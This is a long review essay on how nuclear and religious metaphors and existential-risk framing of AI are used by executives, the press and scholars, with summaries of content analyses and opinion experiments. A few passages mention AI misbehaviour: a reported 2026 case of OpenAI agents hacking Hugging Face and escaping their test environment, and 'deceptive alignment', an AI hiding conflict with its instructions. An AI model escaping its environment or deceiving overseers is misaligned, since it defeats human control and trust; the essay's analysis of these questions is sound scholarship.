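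Some critics add, correctly, that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to unite governments, but Hiroshima did not unite them for long. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, think Moscow saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. If they are right, a terrible AI accident would not by itself produce an agreement.

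Altman has also suggested a domestic regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants. The Decoder linked OpenAI's proposal for an international agency to his request for a regulator at a Senate hearing earlier the same month, and people often confuse the two ideas. The domestic proposal compares AI with a power plant rather than a bomb. This comparison is stronger because a domestic regulator would not need an agreement with China or have to search for hidden foreign projects.

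Hatz describes the research on domestic safety rules as quite optimistic. Its proposals include making developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, requiring them to report accidents and near misses, and adapting the nuclear industry's insurance and liability rules. The main difficulty is that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model, so a regulator could demand proof of safety that nobody yet knows how to supply.

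### Chips as uranium

On 20 January 2026 Amodei criticised the US government's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said in an interview at Davos (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He added that it was like making such a sale and then bragging that "Boeing made the casings" (eWeek, *Davos 2026*, 2026).

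Amodei's motives for the remark are unclear. Two months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so he was attacking a prospective investor's business, which he is unlikely to have done for an easy advantage. But Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, who would gain from better chips.

The comparison is bad if taken literally. The technology writer Siegler points out in *AI Am Become Death* that North Korea already has nuclear weapons and that a chip is only an ingredient of AI. Uranium is a closer counterpart to chips, since bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium and frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Sastry and colleagues, in a study Hatz covers, argue that chips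 give governments a means of controlling AI that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects and few firms can make them.

They also say the comparison has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than uranium. Once someone releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and copy them, which is impossible with a warhead. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to run one trained elsewhere, because running a model takes much less computing power. Controls on chips can therefore slow the people who train the most capable models but do little about models already in circulation. Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear treaties, is more hopeful about verifying an AI treaty if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in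 advance.

### The same history for opposite policies

Hatz offers the best defence of the nuclear comparison, arguing that much of its value doesn't depend on close similarity. Ideas from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, can help people describe a rivalry over AI precisely even where it differs from the nuclear one. Past failures can be instructive too. Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and concluded that a laboratory should not postpone safety research in the hope that its lead will last. And because statesmen once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy, people can propose something equally ambitious for AI without sounding absurd.

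This is a good defence of scholarship, although Hatz's selection method favours it. The review excluded works that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI, so works that dismissed the comparison as useless were less likely to qualify. The defence also barely applies to a chief executive speaking at Davos, who doesn't have a historian's 40 pages to explain the differences. An audience that hears "nuclear weapons" and "North Korea" in one sentence will mostly notice the similarity.

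The nuclear comparison also doesn't imply a particular policy. In 2023 Hendrycks used the history of nuclear weapons to call for cooperation, and in 2024 the congressional commission used it to call for a race. Both could cite real events, since the people who rushed to build the bomb were soon discussing how to give up national control of it. Amodei uses the comparison to call for restraint in selling to China, but not necessarily for restraint at home.

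By 2025, Hendrycks and two co-authors had combined several of these positions in one strategy. As Hatz summarises it, the strategy would strengthen American competitiveness, keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, and deter any state from seeking dominance through superintelligence by making its AI facilities vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors called the deterrence part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

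Nuclear language can also coexist with very little regulation. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners in February 2025 and noted that both parties wanted to beat China, while the administration and Congress planned few rules for the industry. A politician convinced that AI is as important as the atomic bomb might vote for a licence, a subsidy or an export ban, so someone who measures only support for regulation could miss most of the effect of nuclear language.

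Siegler argues that if AI resembled a nuclear weapon, the government should take over its production, since no private firm may own a nuclear bomb. He thinks the comparison helped worsen the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon early in 2026, and he wants people to drop it because AI has good uses and an atomic bomb has none. His last point is an objection to calling AI a weapon, but not to comparing it with nuclear technology as a whole, which includes power stations and cancer treatment.

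### Demons, magic and gods

Religious language about AI varies as much as nuclear language does. Musk's line about "summoning the demon" is a warning about control, since in the old stories the demon usually overpowers the person who called it. Altman's best-known phrase is not threatening. In November 2023 he told the Financial Times that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other offerings were only "channels into our one single product", which was "magic intelligence in the sky" (quoted in Today in the Markets). The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* reported that he also said in the interview that he hoped to raise more money from Microsoft.

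Altman's phrase shows how such language can suit a fundraiser, because it is harder to put an upper limit on the value of magic than on that of a chatbot, which has competitors and a price. The example is easy to overstate, since Altman may have been joking about cloud computing, and Microsoft had already invested heavily in OpenAI without the phrase.

A few people are serious when they talk about building gods. Giulio Prisco, a founder of the Turing Church movement, wrote in 2018 that humanity would "find Gods", "build Gods" and "become Gods", and use advanced technology to resurrect the dead. Prisco is a transhumanist, someone who wants to overcome human limits through technology, but he admits that most transhumanists prefer to leave God out of it.

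### Geraci and Singler

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular science books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that in both, believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. In the AI version, people resent the limits of the body and look forward to a virtual world, which they expect to enter by copying their minds into machines. They expect to live there forever because the copies can always be replaced.

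Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, added that belief in this future had become ubiquitous in public discussion of robotics and AI. His later book, excerpted in ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, connects such hopes to Christian theology and to American anxieties about the Soviet Union. The nuclear and religious comparisons may overlap in listeners' minds, since for decades the bomb was the most familiar modern picture of the end of the world.

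Geraci's account fits promises about AI much better than warnings. A biblical apocalypse ends well for the faithful, and the books Geraci read describe a heaven and new bodies after the upheaval. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone predicts only the upheaval.

In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) studied ordinary users instead of authors. She collected 181 tweets containing the title phrase, posted between September 2014 and October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. The largest group, 54 tweets, used the phrase in a general way. Others concerned work in the gig economy (33), the success of something the user had posted (31) or a good recommendation (19). Some tweets belonged to more than one type. Only 26, about one in seven, contained any specifically religious element beyond the phrase itself, such as a prayer or an altar.

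The most popular tweet came in March 2018 from Keith Coleman, a Twitter executive, who had overheard a Lyft driver say, "I've been blessed by the algorithm." Singler suggests that drivers talk like this because an algorithm they cannot inspect affects how much they earn. This explanation is persuasive and requires no belief in superintelligence, since people thank or curse whatever controls their luck. Singler acknowledges that the phrase was rare and does not claim that its use was growing. The tweets also concerned recommendation and job-matching software, not frontier AI, and they cannot show whether religious language changes what anyone buys or votes for.

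The Social Science Research Council's more recent essay *Digital intervention* argues that scholars who criticise AI need the study of religion, and observes that AI has fuelled the dreams and financial investments of executives, officials and generals. Nobody in this literature has measured whether the religious part of those dreams was related to the investments.

### How religious leaders responded

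Religious authorities can discuss AI without treating it as a god. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, and devoted it to AI. Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) reports that he called for robust regulation and asked developers to work for the common good rather than for profit. The letter dealt with work and war, which are both present and future concerns. The Pope's most striking word, "disarm", quoted in the headline of USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), came from arms control rather than scripture.

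Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch. A critic could say that the company wanted moral approval, while a supporter could say that it was willing to appear beside someone asking for rules that would bind it. The invitation was less surprising than it looked, because the Vatican had been holding talks with Silicon Valley firms for nearly a decade.

The theologian Noreen Herzfeld, whom Singler quotes, rejects any idea of AI as divine but does use the language of magic. Herzfeld compares the people building AI to Mickey Mouse as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom causes trouble by doing just what it was told. This is close to a standard technical worry that an AI system will pursue a badly chosen goal too literally.

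### Is concern about AI a religion?

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, makes the most systematic recent case that warnings about AI resemble religious prophecies of the end of the world. Thelot describes six stages common to many such prophecies: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, flawed human bodies and minds are the corrupted world, and superintelligence is the prophecy. Mass unemployment follows, and then the danger of extinction. The AI researcher who solves the control problem is the saviour, and the survivors enjoy abundance. Thelot infers from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

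The pattern may explain why promises of paradise and warnings of extinction so often come from the same companies, and why audiences grasp the story so quickly. It also shows the appeal of being the only person who can save everyone, a role critics accuse AI executives of claiming. Legislators who accept executives in that role may give them too much influence over the rules. Thelot doesn't test any of this on an audience, though it could be tested.

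The inference about policy is much weaker. A warning's resemblance to prophecy is evidence against it only if false warnings fit the pattern more often than true ones, and the pattern is loose enough to fit many true ones. In 1974, for example, two chemists correctly warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Scientists later found a hole over Antarctica, governments agreed on a treaty, and the ozone began to recover. These events also include a prophecy, a growing danger and a rescue. Thelot's six stages also combine the beliefs of different people, because those who most expect extinction do not expect the utopia.

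Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 dates on which people have predicted the end of the world. The list is good evidence that such predictions are easy to make and to believe, and a regulator should want better grounds than a speaker's confidence. But a list of extinction predictions could never include a correct one, since nobody would be left to record it. Most of the listed predictions also came from religious traditions, whereas researchers can at least look for early signs in existing models that AI systems will resist control.

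Randall Reed, a scholar of religion, argues that a superintelligent AI might come to have godlike power and would then be dangerous. Singler replies that this overlooks how far such scenarios are products of apocalyptic culture and science fiction. Singler may well be right about where the scenarios came from, but that doesn't settle whether Reed is right about the danger, since fiction can describe real possibilities. The physicist Leo Szilárd read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, conceived the nuclear chain reaction the following year, and was soon trying to keep the idea secret because he thought such a bomb was possible.

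## Close readings of company documents and news coverage

Thelot's comparison of AI warnings with prophecies depends on one reader's judgement of which texts to compare and what they share. Researchers can make such readings easier to check by choosing texts by a stated rule and recording the same features in each. In content analysis, they sort texts into categories and count them. In critical discourse analysis, they examine how wording presents people, events and power, and usually report patterns and quotations instead of counts.

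### Choosing and coding texts

For *Setting the AI Agenda*, a Swedish content analysis, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched a newspaper archive for opinion articles published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, but many mentioned AI only in passing, which left 74 that were about it. They removed the authors' names and divided the articles among three readers: an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist. For each article, the reader wrote a one-sentence summary, assigned a label, chose one of three risk categories (none, short-term or long-term) and explained the choice.

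The results depend heavily on the rules for those categories. An article counted as about risk only if risk was part of its main argument, so a passing mention of extinction did not count. Short-term risks were concrete present problems. Long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence, so that category is wider than existential framing. The researchers do not report how often two readers would have categorized the same article differently.

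A critical discourse analyst also chooses texts and attaches labels, called codes, to passages, but uses finer codes and revises them while reading. One code might mark every passage about a developer's duties, and another every metaphor. The analyst then looks for patterns, asks whom they benefit and what the texts leave out, and relates them to the surrounding history and politics. "Critical" means the analyst openly sides with less powerful groups. Knowing this helps readers, but an analyst who expects companies to abuse their power may find signs of it in almost any wording.

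### One sentence from OpenAI

OpenAI's website carried a sentence that suits this kind of coding. It warned that "the vast power of superintelligence" could be very dangerous and might end in "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Molina Avila (2025), in *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics (LSE), quotes the sentence and sets out five questions, devised by the linguist Ruth Wodak and a colleague, that an analyst can ask of any text. Applied to this sentence, they might give the following codes:

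| Question | What an analyst would record |
|---|---|
| How does the text name people and things? | It names "superintelligence" and "humanity", but nobody who builds the technology. |
| What qualities does it give them? | Superintelligence is powerful and dangerous, and humanity is vulnerable. |
| What is the argument? | Great power brings great danger. The sentence before it makes the matching argument that superintelligence could solve many of the world's problems. |
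| From whose point of view? | A general one, with no "we" or "I". |
| Which words strengthen or soften it? | "Vast", "very" and "even" strengthen it, and "could" softens it. |

A content analyst using the Swedish rules would record much less. If the warning was part of the page's main argument, the analyst would put the page in the long-term category.

Analysts can disagree about the next step, interpretation. Molina Avila argues that pairing danger with benefit makes advanced AI seem necessary and OpenAI seem responsible, and that leaving out present harms suggests that all the risks lie in the future. The coding gives some support to a related complaint, that the wording makes the danger appear to come from the technology and not from a company that chose to build it. The omission of present harms is weaker evidence, because nobody would expect a sentence about superintelligence to mention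 biased hiring software. It would matter more if the rest of the website neglected such harms too.

The coding also cannot show why OpenAI wrote the sentence, since a company could have published the same words because it feared extinction or because it wanted to impress investors. It cannot show whether the sentence changed the mind of a senator or shareholder who read it, either. Researchers would have to question or observe readers to learn that, and none of the textual studies here did so.

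Molina Avila's wider conclusion, that OpenAI's focus on the future may divert attention from current harms, deserves only a little weight. The dissertation covers one company and draws only on Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony, two interviews from 2023 and OpenAI's safety pages from June 2024. Molina Avila found the interviews by searching YouTube for "OpenAI on risks", which would favour interviews about danger, and did not count how often each kind of risk came up. Some of the readings are also strained. For example, Molina Avila cites OpenAI's stated wish to move discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios to concrete measurements" as evidence that the company plays down present harms. OpenAI's next sentence, about looking beyond today's risks, fits that interpretation better.

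### The safety documents of three companies

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied a larger and more systematic collection. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 relevant results from each company, for a total of 75 documents, excluding marketing and anything by outside authors. They finished collecting them by July 2025. Just over half were blog-style updates on topics such as new policies and committees. The rest were opinion pieces, research and help pages.

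The first author drafted codes from a random selection of documents and revised them with the second author. Both then separately coded five more documents per company, compared results and revised the codes again. They repeated this step before the first author coded the whole collection. One set of codes covered what companies discussed, such as a developer's responsibilities or the limits of enforcement, and the other covered how they discussed it, including metaphors and calls for cautious innovation.

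De and colleagues found three main ways the companies presented themselves as authorities on safety. The first was technical expertise. OpenAI argued that to deal with advanced AI's effects on society it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. This claim is commercially important because it makes building the most powerful models a condition of making them safe. The second was ethical purpose, as when OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity. The third was formal governance. OpenAI named the board members and security officials who sat on or advised its safety committee, and Anthropic announced that the head of a Washington think tank had joined the trust that helps oversee the company.

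The companies said they shared responsibility with users, governments and civil society. But De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to answer for harm that has happened. The documents contained many promises about prevention and very little about who would face consequences for harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, warning that changes could "place unfair blame" or hold back innovation. This is the study's most useful finding for regulators, because anyone can check it by looking for a passage that identifies who would answer for harm.

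De and colleagues suspect that the vagueness is strategic, but it may also reflect real confusion. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports interviews in which AI professionals also had trouble deciding who was responsible for AI's effects. Most often they blamed the data. One man who sold AI customer-service tools said that because people build on one another's work, "no one has full accountability". He said this in a confidential interview, where he had much less reason to protect a company's image than someone writing a corporate web page.

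Some of De and colleagues' other interpretations would be hard to prove wrong. Google wrote that a few uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the decisions to companies "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues read this as strengthening Google's authority over everything else. If Google had claimed authority over those uses too, they would presumably have counted that as a claim to authority. Similarly, they treat Anthropic's request that regulation be "as surgical as possible" as an attempt to limit oversight, although the same document urged governments to act promptly.

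The companies' nuclear comparisons were mostly about inspection. Anthropic likened the testing of AI models to radiation monitoring at power stations and flight tests for new aircraft, and Google listed nuclear technology with in vitro fertilisation and space exploration as past inventions that raised ethical questions. The documents mentioned nuclear weapons mainly as something AI might help people make. These references are much milder than Amodei's remark at Davos about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which the study would have missed because it covered only documents on company websites. The study also didn't search for "extinction" or "existential", so it cannot show how common existential framing is in what these companies publish.

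### Existential risk in academic papers

Some of the companies' vocabulary comes from research. Google's documents, for example, discuss "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system hides its conflict with human instructions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed academic work on existential risk from AI to identify its assumptions. They searched two databases in September 2024 and found 233 publications, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that dealt with the subject only briefly. At least two of the three authors read each one.

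Bareis and colleagues concluded that many of the papers rely on speculative concepts. A large share linked loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or free will, and often assumed that machines would acquire these without explaining how. The papers defined artificial general intelligence poorly, and hardly any discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, money and politics. The researchers also noticed dramatic names outside the papers, such as "Humanity's Last Exam", a difficult test for AI models that was previously called "Humanity's Last Stand".

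The review is particularly good on numerical predictions. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another suggested that building AI around language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make researchers look like experts who can calculate the future. The same could be said of p(doom). The gap between the two papers suggests that readers should pay more attention to the assumptions than to the figures.

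These criticisms show that some academic arguments are weak, but not that the danger is unreal. An AI system could escape human control without being conscious. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 got out of their test environment, and this was a problem whether or not they were self-aware. The complaint about chips and money applies more strongly to papers that predict dates than to papers about what would happen if such a system existed.

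The review covered only peer-reviewed work, so it also excluded most of what legislators and investors are likely to read. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. They also say that powerful companies promote the idea of general AI "to bolster the value of their companies", which may be true but is not something a review of 81 academic papers can establish.

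### What newspapers printed

Long-term risk was part of the main argument in 11 of the 74 Swedish opinion articles, compared with 31 for short-term risk. The other 32 made no central argument about risk. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, articles on short-term risk increased sharply, while those on long-term risk rose more modestly. This counts against the strongest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which talk of extinction drives immediate harms out of the debate. A weaker version could still be true, since there might have been even more articles about bias or job loss if nobody had mentioned extinction.

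Bruinsma and colleagues mainly wanted to know who was leading the debate. Academics wrote 31 of the articles, more than any other group, and eight of the 11 on long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of those 11. Computer scientists wrote none of them and concentrated on short-term risks. Politicians wrote about a dozen articles, mostly without any central argument about risk, and none on long-term risk. People in industry seldom wrote about long-term risk, so in Sweden existential framing reached the opinion pages largely through a few professors. But companies can also try to influence politicians in private meetings, which a study of newspapers would not detect.

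The British press gave extinction more attention. For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), another LSE master's dissertation, Horváthová found 196 relevant British newspaper articles that mentioned existential risk between 30 November 2022 and 30 May 2023. The number of articles rose over the six months and peaked in May. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement cannot explain the earlier rise, because it came out on the last day of that period. Most of the articles mentioned existential risk only in passing, typically quoting a famous person on the danger before moving on to another subject.

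*The Independent* exaggerated the statement's comparison with nuclear war, much as the organisers' own press release had. Its headline, which Horváthová analysed, was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn", although the signatories had compared the two dangers only in how much priority they deserve.

Horváthová's dissertation deserves limited weight too. Its detailed analysis covers just five articles, and Horváthová acknowledges that left-wing politics and opposition to talk of distant AI catastrophes influenced the work. It also wrongly describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute. Its count of 196 articles and its observation that most mentions were brief are more useful than its interpretations, because another researcher could repeat the search.

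Larger studies confirm that news coverage became more concerned with danger, but they measure danger very broadly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) searched for words linked to situations such as giving a warning or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related theme rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards, and the share containing warnings tripled. But the words included "risk", "harm" and even "safe", so an article about a data leak could count as much as one about extinction. The study also found more references to unspecified "AI risks".

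*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles about AI's negative impacts. The American outlets with the most articles were *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider*, so investors could easily have seen such stories in their usual reading. But because the collection includes only negative stories, it cannot show whether AI coverage as a whole became more negative. Neither study's totals separate extinction or nuclear terms from other dangers, so they cannot show whether existential or weapons framing grew.

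Anthis and colleagues used software to find themes in 371,312 newspaper articles, published between January 2018 and June 2024, and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. The software gives words used in similar contexts similar lists of numbers, then looks for groups of related words. In the group the researchers named "Existential Risk", the closest words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Paradise and destruction therefore appear in similar contexts on Twitter, much as they do in the predictions that Geraci and Thelot compared with religion.

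Existential risk was one theme among many, including vacuum cleaners, cancer, customer service and self-driving cars. The Twitter posts end in April 2023, before the extinction statement, so they cannot show its effect. The interviews also include an example of religious language used without theological meaning. The salesman said that some companies' technical staff had tried to build what they called a "God bot". When he and his colleagues told one bank's version that their laptop was broken, it replied that it didn't understand.

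### Did executives soften their language?

In June 2026 several writers reported that AI companies were dropping the language of catastrophe. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) predicted that "existential" would give way to "enterprise-grade" because bankers wanted calmer language before the companies went public. Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* ("Now AI companies want to reassure us that all will be well", 2026), published the same day, said chief executives had realised that apocalyptic forecasts no longer helped business.

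The evidence for the bankers' role is weak. The State of AI relies on Newport, who reported that some investors were privately asking founders to stop frightening customers. The investors are anonymous, and the website promotes a company that produces editorial content for businesses. Investors may well have made such requests, but that would not show that anyone complied.

The companies' 2026 publications mostly contradict the story. Less than a week before those articles appeared, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had, within the same fortnight, published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI development, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. That autumn, Anthropic used the word "existential" in its prospectus, where bankers would most have wanted it removed. Lawyers may have insisted on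 the word, but Amodei had made his comparison with North Korea that January, when no lawyer required it.

Altman's language began to change well before the supposed pressure from bankers, and his warnings and reassurances overlapped. In May 2023 he told senators that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", but in the same testimony he said that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks". In an interview that year he predicted that AI would make earlier technological revolutions look small, and that people who wanted to sit around and do nothing would be able to. By the end of 2023, about two and a half years before the supposed pressure, he was saying that he did not expect extinction. OpenAI's website still carried its sentence about human extinction in June 2024, so the company's published position and its chief executive's remarks did not always match.

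Companies may still have become more reassuring in sales meetings and advertisements while continuing to warn governments. To test this, researchers would need to compare the same kind of text from the same company over several years, such as its advertisements from 2023 and 2026. A comparison of Altman's testimony with Anthropic's prospectus could not separate a change over time from differences between the two companies and the two kinds of document.

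It is also unclear whether investors wanted a change. Peck reported in September that the possibility of an AI apocalypse did not seem to trouble them (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). That month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of extinction "complete nonsense" (Direct Message News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies that issue the warnings, and would gain as much as almost anyone if frightening claims brought more money into AI. Huang may dismiss the warnings because he thinks they are false, or because he expects them to lead to export controls and regulation.

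## Randomised experiments on the public

Company documents and newspaper articles show what people could have read about AI, but not how reading it affected them. Asking readers for their opinions would not show this reliably either, because people who already fear AI may be more likely to open an article about extinction, and their fear would then look like an effect of the article.

Random assignment gets round this problem. If chance alone decides who reads a message, readers and non-readers will include about the same mix of worried and relaxed people, and of every other kind of person, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. The non-readers' answers can then stand in for what the readers would otherwise have said:

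average effect = average answer of readers − average answer of non-readers

The groups will still differ a little by chance, which matters most when an experiment finds no effect. If half of people support a new AI law and the message changes no one's mind, a gap of up to about six percentage points between two groups of 500 would not be surprising. So if an experiment of this size finds no difference, the message probably did not move opinion by 15 points, but it could have moved it by three. It may also have frightened some people and annoyed others, leaving the average unchanged.

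### Extinction headlines and immediate harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, used this method to test the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so they could not simply pick out the most striking results afterwards.

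In each study, some participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in tone. In Study 1, participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. In Study 3 they asked for all three ratings.

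The effects of the existential headlines were:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
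| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

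A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers often call a result significant when P is below 0.05. At that threshold, about one in 20 tests of a nonexistent effect will give a false positive. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects existed and the tests were independent, they should expect three or four false positives, and would have about a 3% chance (0.95 to the power of 69) of getting none. Adjusted P values allow for this by raising each P value to reflect the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each P value by that number.

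The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm. Ratings rose by 7% of the scale's range in Study 1 and 6% in Study 3. On the ten-point version of the question in Study 3, the rise was only about 3% and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The effect therefore seems real but small, and it depends partly on how the researchers asked the question.

If existential framing distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Six of the seven changes in those ratings were increases, although only one increase remained significant after adjustment. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in Study 2, is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but a value this close to the threshold, on either side, is some evidence rather than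 proof.

Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise instead. The reported P value implies that the true change in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40. This makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely among American Prolific users, but not a fall of 0.1. Study 2 also differed in that half of its participants were British and each participant rated one statement of each kind instead of every statement. But the most likely explanation for the different results is that chance exaggerated the fall in Study 2.

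Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair and more cautious than their title. However, participants could rate both extinction and biased hiring nine out of ten, while a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Ranking the risks would be closer to that choice. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings, but the article's main text does not report the results.

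The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. In Study 3, participants thought existential harm less likely than immediate harm, but rated its impact about the same. Taken literally, the ratings mean that participants thought a catastrophe for humanity would be about as bad as biased algorithms or job losses. Participants may instead have given a high rating to anything serious, or found the catastrophe too hard to imagine.

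The experiments varied the topic of the headlines but not the speaker. Critics mainly complain that executives talk about extinction to draw attention away from other issues, and readers may react differently to an executive than to a newspaper.

### Support for regulation

People can worry more about AI without wanting a new law. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about a petition for responsible AI development, including whether they would sign it, and in Study 2 they measured support for AI governance. A legislator would find these answers more useful than ratings of AI's capability, but the main text doesn't report them either. The article's finding about distraction therefore doesn't show whether extinction headlines make people want stricter rules. Hoes and Gilardi have archived their data publicly, so other researchers can check.

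Messages about more ordinary risks can raise support for regulation. In a May 2024 US survey of about 3,000 people, some participants read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about AI's risks, including errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. Others read a matching article about AI's benefits, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. The article on risks raised participants' ratings of the importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits did not lower them.

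Despite random assignment, that result may be biased, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article and the control group had no article to read. They ended up with 1,330 people in the control group and fewer than 900 in each of the others. If impatient people care less about regulation, removing them only from the article groups would raise those groups' averages even if the articles changed nobody's mind. Comparing the two article groups with each other would avoid this problem.

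An earlier experiment used a much shorter message that did mention extinction. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The rest read a sentence about AI making people safer and solving the world's problems, both sentences, or neither. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where a higher score meant a more favourable view of AI.

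The average score was 2.41 among people who read only the sentence about danger and 2.50 among those who read neither sentence, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who read only the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, significantly higher than the danger group but not significantly higher than the group that read neither. Those who read both averaged 2.55, close to the average for those who read neither. People usually hear both sides in public debate, so an experiment that presents only warnings may exaggerate their effect outside the survey.

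Some participants also saw pictures. Those of film villains, including a killer robot from the *Terminator* films, had no clear effect on their own. But people who saw them with the sentence about danger averaged 2.22, the lowest score of any combination, while those who saw pictures of Siri and Alexa with the hopeful sentence averaged 2.70. Each of the 16 combinations had only about 120 people, so the ranking of any one combination is uncertain. Even so, illustrating a warning with a *Terminator* picture may make it more effective.

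### Arms races and nuclear comparisons

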